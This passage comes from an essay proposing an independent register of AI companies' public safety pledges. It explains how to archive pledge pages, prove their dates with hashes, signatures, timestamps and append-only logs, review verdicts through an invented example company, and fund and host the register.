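"Revised" is the easiest label to abuse, because a company could avoid ever being marked "missed" by rewriting each promise just before it fell due. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The register should therefore keep the old entry, add a separate entry for the new wording that links back to it, and count the revisions made shortly before a deadline. A change made after the deadline would not remove a "missed" label.

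The register should also publish the number of pledges in every category. Suppose a company has made 100 pledges, and reviewers mark 40 as met, 10 as missed, 20 as revised and 30 as impossible to determine. Those 40 are 80% of the pledges marked met or missed, but only 40% of the total. Both figures are accurate, but the company would cite the higher one and its critics the lower one.

### How to prove that a copy is old

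Whoever runs the register must be able to show, years later, that its copy of a page dates from the day given in the entry. This takes four steps, and free software exists for each.

A program visits the page and records everything the server sends, including images and scripts. It saves this in a WARC file, the usual format for web archives. A newer format, WACZ, which the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* dates to January 2021, zips WARC files together with an index. A library can then copy one file and open the page from it, even if the original website is gone.

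The program next hashes every file in the package, lists the hashes in a manifest, and then hashes the manifest too. If someone later alters a file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and correcting the manifest to hide this changes the manifest's own hash. With the common SHA-256 method, the manifest's hash is 32 bytes long however large the package is.

Whoever made the copy then signs that hash. *WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) describes how to do this with a website's security certificate, so that readers can confirm that, say, a particular university's server signed the copy. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab has published a small program for this step and the next one.

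The last step is a trusted timestamp. The archivist sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The service sees only the hash and is allowed to check only its length and type, so it would also stamp the hash of a forged copy.

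A timestamp shows that a file existed before a certain moment, but not how long it had existed. Someone could make a file in 2023 and have it stamped in 2026. Kreymer and colleagues therefore require the stated creation time to be within ten minutes of the timestamp.

A digital signature may also fail to verify after its expiry date, even though the signed document is still valid (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). Anyone who wants to keep pledges for ten years should remember to get a new timestamp, which is a small job, before the old one lapses. The new timestamp should cover both the file and the old timestamp.

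### A log that nobody can quietly edit

Timestamps protect each file separately, so the register's operator can still delete an embarrassing entry along with its timestamp. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't alter or delete existing ones without detection.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same method could log any kind of data. The method arranges hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it.

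Suppose the log has four snapshots. The program hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again, until one is left:

a = hash(snapshot 1), b = hash(snapshot 2), c = hash(snapshot 3), d = hash(snapshot 4)

g = hash(a, b), h = hash(c, d)

k = hash(g, h)

The top hash, *k*, depends on every snapshot in the log. (The standard also adds a different byte in front of snapshots and joined hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

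A reader who has snapshot 1 can check that it is in the log without downloading the other three. The reader computes *a*, gets *b* and *h* from the log, and works up to the top. If the result matches the published *k*, the log contains snapshot 1 exactly as the reader has it.

This proof stays small because the tree gains a level only when the number of snapshots doubles. Twenty doublings take one snapshot to 1,048,576, so a log of a million snapshots needs a proof of about 20 hashes:

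20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Open Terms Archive checks the 56 documents in its Bremen collection twice a day, which comes to 40,880 checks a year. At that rate, a register would take more than 24 years to log a million checks.

Readers can also check that nobody has removed anything from the log. Suppose a journalist wrote down the top hash, *k*, when the log had four snapshots, and it now has seven. The operator supplies one more hash, *l*, which covers the three new snapshots, and the journalist computes hash(*k*, *l*). If the result matches the new top hash, the first four snapshots are all still there and unchanged. For a log of a million snapshots, this second kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes.

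One serious limit of the method is that a dishonest operator could show the journalist one version of the log and everyone else another. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues say people still have to treat the operator as a trusted third party. Libraries and newsrooms could make this deception much harder by regularly publishing and comparing the top hashes they were given.

The operator could also fail to log a snapshot at all. Under Certificate Transparency, browsers can refuse certificates that aren't in a log, so the companies that issue certificates have a strong reason to submit them all. AI companies have no similar reason to log their pledges, because people don't refuse to use a model when its maker's pledges are missing from a register. A government that collects pledges could create a weaker incentive by announcing only those that companies had already logged.

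If companies did log their own pledges, they could also sign them. A March 2026 standard by Birkholz and colleagues describes a general system in which an organization signs a statement, a log checks that it meets the entry rules, and the organization gets a receipt. They designed it for software supply chains, to ensure that people who make official statements can "not hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". A signed pledge would be better evidence than any snapshot, because the company could hardly say that an archive had made it up.

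### Why several archives should save the same page

None of these steps shows that the copy was accurate to begin with. Kreymer and colleagues state that ordinary web technology can't prove what a server sent. The encrypted connection between a browser and a website protects the page in transit but leaves no signed record that the user could show to anyone else. An archivist could therefore edit a pledge, hash the edited version and get a valid timestamp for it.

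An archive could also change a page after saving it. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) built a deliberately untrustworthy archive to demonstrate this. In July 2017 it saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide. The saved page showed a level of 406.31 parts per million in August and 270.31 in October.

People have already questioned archived pages in public disputes. In April 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid, facing criticism over old blog posts, said that someone had tampered with her blog, the Internet Archive's copies of it, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban, Klein and colleagues argue in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that an independent record of the pages would have strengthened the Archive's case. Such a record could have ruled out changes to the archived copies, but not changes to the blog before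 the Archive saved it.

An archive's own hashes are weak evidence that its pages are unchanged, because anyone who could alter the pages might alter the hashes too. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed publishing the hashes as web pages and having several other archives save them.

A register should hash the stored file, which doesn't change, rather than the page as it appears in a browser. Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times over 442 days, and 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, usually for harmless reasons. Scripts ran differently, archives added banners with current information, and images came from whichever saved copy was nearest in date. Most public archives don't let outsiders download the stored files, so a register would have to make its own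 copies and use the Wayback Machine to corroborate them.

The more archives there are, the more often they will disagree. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, adapts an old joke about clocks to say that "the person with two archives is never sure" what a page looked like. But someone with a single archive may feel sure and still be wrong. Two archives can differ because they saved a page an hour apart, on either side of an edit, or because the company shows different text in different countries, and either would be worth knowing. It's better to compare the wording of the pledge than the whole page, since the rest of the page will nearly always differ.

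| Piece | Existing standard | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive file | WARC, WACZ | What the program recorded | That the company's server really sent it |
| Hash | SHA-256 | That the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash | When that was |
| Signature | WACZ signing | Who vouches for the copy | That they are honest |
| Timestamp | RFC 3161 | That the file existed before a given time | When someone made it, or whether it is genuine |
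| Append-only log | Certificate Transparency | That nobody has removed or altered an entry | That every snapshot got in |
| Several archives | None | That separate observers saw the same words | That the company kept its promise |

A new register probably doesn't need all of this at once. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, companies argued about what their promises meant, not whether a saved copy was genuine. Saving each page in three places and timestamping the files would cost little and cover most of the risk. The log becomes more useful as the register ages and people have more reason to distrust whoever runs it.

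### Who would do the work

Software should check the pages for changes, because no person will compare dozens of documents twice a day for years. Volunteers can look for evidence, and a small panel should rule on disputed wording. Panel members should sign their verdicts and declare any ties to AI companies.

Two reviewers should judge each pledge separately, with a third to decide when they disagree. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. If reviewers disagreed at a similar rate, a register issuing 200 verdicts a year would need 400 judgments from the first two reviewers and about 49 from the third. If each took two hours, the total would be roughly 900 hours, or half of one person's working year.

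Companies should see a draft verdict and have a fixed time to answer, perhaps two weeks. The register would then publish the verdict with the company's full answer beside it, or "no reply" if there was none, so a company could not delay the verdict by staying silent. A reply could prevent some mistakes. Salesforce, for example, could have settled the question about its reward programme with one sentence and a link.

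Anyone should be able to appeal a verdict, including critics who think it was too lenient. Reviewers who weren't involved in the first verdict should hear the appeal, and that verdict should stay visible whatever they decide.

For example, the chief executive of Larkfield AI, an invented company, might write this pledge on 11 January 2027: "By 30 June 2027 we will publish the results of an independent security test of our flagship models."

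| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Three archives save the page, and the register timestamps its copy | Pending |
| 25 January | The register publishes its reading: a named outside firm, a public document, and every model that Larkfield calls a flagship on the day of the deadline. Larkfield replies that it will leave out details that could help an attacker, and the reviewers accept this | Pending |
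| 14 June | Software finds that the page now promises "a summary" by 30 September. Larkfield has announced nothing. A volunteer confirms that two other archives had the old wording the day before | First entry: revised. Second entry: pending |
| 29 September | Larkfield publishes two pages that name the testing firm and cover one of its two flagship models | Second entry: pending |
| 12 October | One reviewer says "met", the other says "partly met", and a third agrees with the second. Larkfield gets the draft | Second entry: pending |
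| 26 October | Larkfield replies that it was about to retire the other model. The register publishes the verdict and the reply | Second entry: partly met |
| 30 November | Larkfield appeals. New reviewers find a saved product page from 30 September that lists both models as flagships | Second entry: partly met, appeal rejected |

Someone who visited Larkfield's website in 2029 would find a summary published a day before its deadline. The register would also show them that the company had extended that deadline by three months, weakened its commitment and tested only half of what it sold as its best work. They still wouldn't know whether the test was any good, because the "Partly met" rating describes the document and the reviewers never saw the security controls.

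### Keeping it going

Storage is a small part of the cost. If each snapshot takes five megabytes, a register that saves 40,880 of them a year needs about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Most of the money would go on people. Some scorecards and trackers are no longer updated, which suggests that one enthusiast's spare time isn't enough to keep a register going.

The register's funding shouldn't come from the companies it lists, either as donations or as fees for a verdict. A foundation whose wealth is mostly in AI shares would have much the same conflict. Having several funders who commit for five years or more would help, so that no single funder could close the register by losing interest or taking offence at a verdict.

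At least two libraries should hold complete copies of the files, the log and the software, with permission to publish them. The operator should name a successor and agree with it on what triggers the handover, such as 90 days without an update. The successor would need the web address and the list of upcoming deadlines, but should use a new signing key so readers can tell which organization signed each copy. Someone should rehearse the handover once a year by rebuilding the register from a library's copy.

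Legal threats are a bigger danger for a small operator than for a newspaper. Careful wording helps, because "We found no public document by the deadline" is much easier to defend in court than "the company lied", and it is usually all the reviewers know. The operator would also need insurance and a lawyer who could answer a threatening letter before frightened staff deleted anything.

A court might still order the register to take down a page because of copyright or someone's privacy. Nobody can delete anything from the log, but it needs to hold only hashes, so the operator could remove the page and leave its hash in place. Readers would see that a document used to be there, and anyone with a lawful copy could prove that their copy was the same document.

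### Who should run it

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Can specialize and publish quickly | Relies on a few donors and staff, and may also campaign |
| University | Has libraries, and usually outlives its projects | Grants end, researchers move, and AI companies may fund other departments |
| Government | Can demand records and set rules for registering pledges | May have negotiated the pledges itself, and priorities change after elections |
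| Industry body | Could see private evidence | Its members would pay for verdicts on themselves |

Open Terms Archive's collection in Bremen shows that a university can host the archiving side on a modest scale, with some help from volunteers.

Governments could do more than anyone else to keep pledges checkable, if they wanted to. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national governments keep a central database of frontier models, to which developers would have to report safety information before releasing a model to the public. The database would track models rather than promises, but it would work well alongside a record of promises. In the dispute over Google's "Deep Think" mode, for example, an official record of which model it ran on could have settled whether new safety tests were due. But governments lose interest. Wang and colleagues note that the US government rescinded President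 Biden's executive order on AI but never undid the voluntary commitments, which left companies with promises to an administration that was no longer in office.

Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported in September 2026 that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organization to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and answers to a government regulator. An AI version that answered only to its members could supply useful evidence to a register of pledges, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether those members had kept their pledges.

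It would probably be best to split the job between two institutions. For example, a university library could hold the copies and run the log, while a nonprofit appoints the reviewers and publishes the verdicts. The nonprofit then couldn't rewrite the evidence after a bad verdict, and the library wouldn't have to take sides. If the nonprofit closed, another could continue from the same records.

### Would companies cooperate?

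A company's lawyers might object that answering a register's questions only creates evidence for use in court. *Bloomberg Government's Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports a reply to a similar objection about a proposed federal database of AI incidents. Jeanmarie, of the nonprofit The Future Society, argued that a company that takes part in safety monitoring and acts on what it learns has "documented evidence of due diligence" if it is later sued. The article also quotes doubt that such a policy would be adopted.

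The argument works well only for companies that keep most of their promises, since a long list of dated entries marked "met" would look good to a judge or a customer. SB 53 has weakened it further for other companies by making admissions riskier.

A register of public promises doesn't need the companies' permission. Its maintainers can save the text of each promise, note the deadline and look for evidence whether or not the company answers. Company cooperation would mostly reduce the number of entries marked "cannot be determined".

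Voluntary pledges are still worth tracking as new laws arrive. California's law, for example, leaves out many of them, and where a law holds a company to its own published framework, the regulator can use a dated copy of that framework as evidence.

The full system may not be worth building for a few dozen companies, and a first version could be much simpler. The thirty promises due by the end of January 2027 would fit in a spreadsheet. Two people could save the pages, write to the six companies and publish the answers in February.
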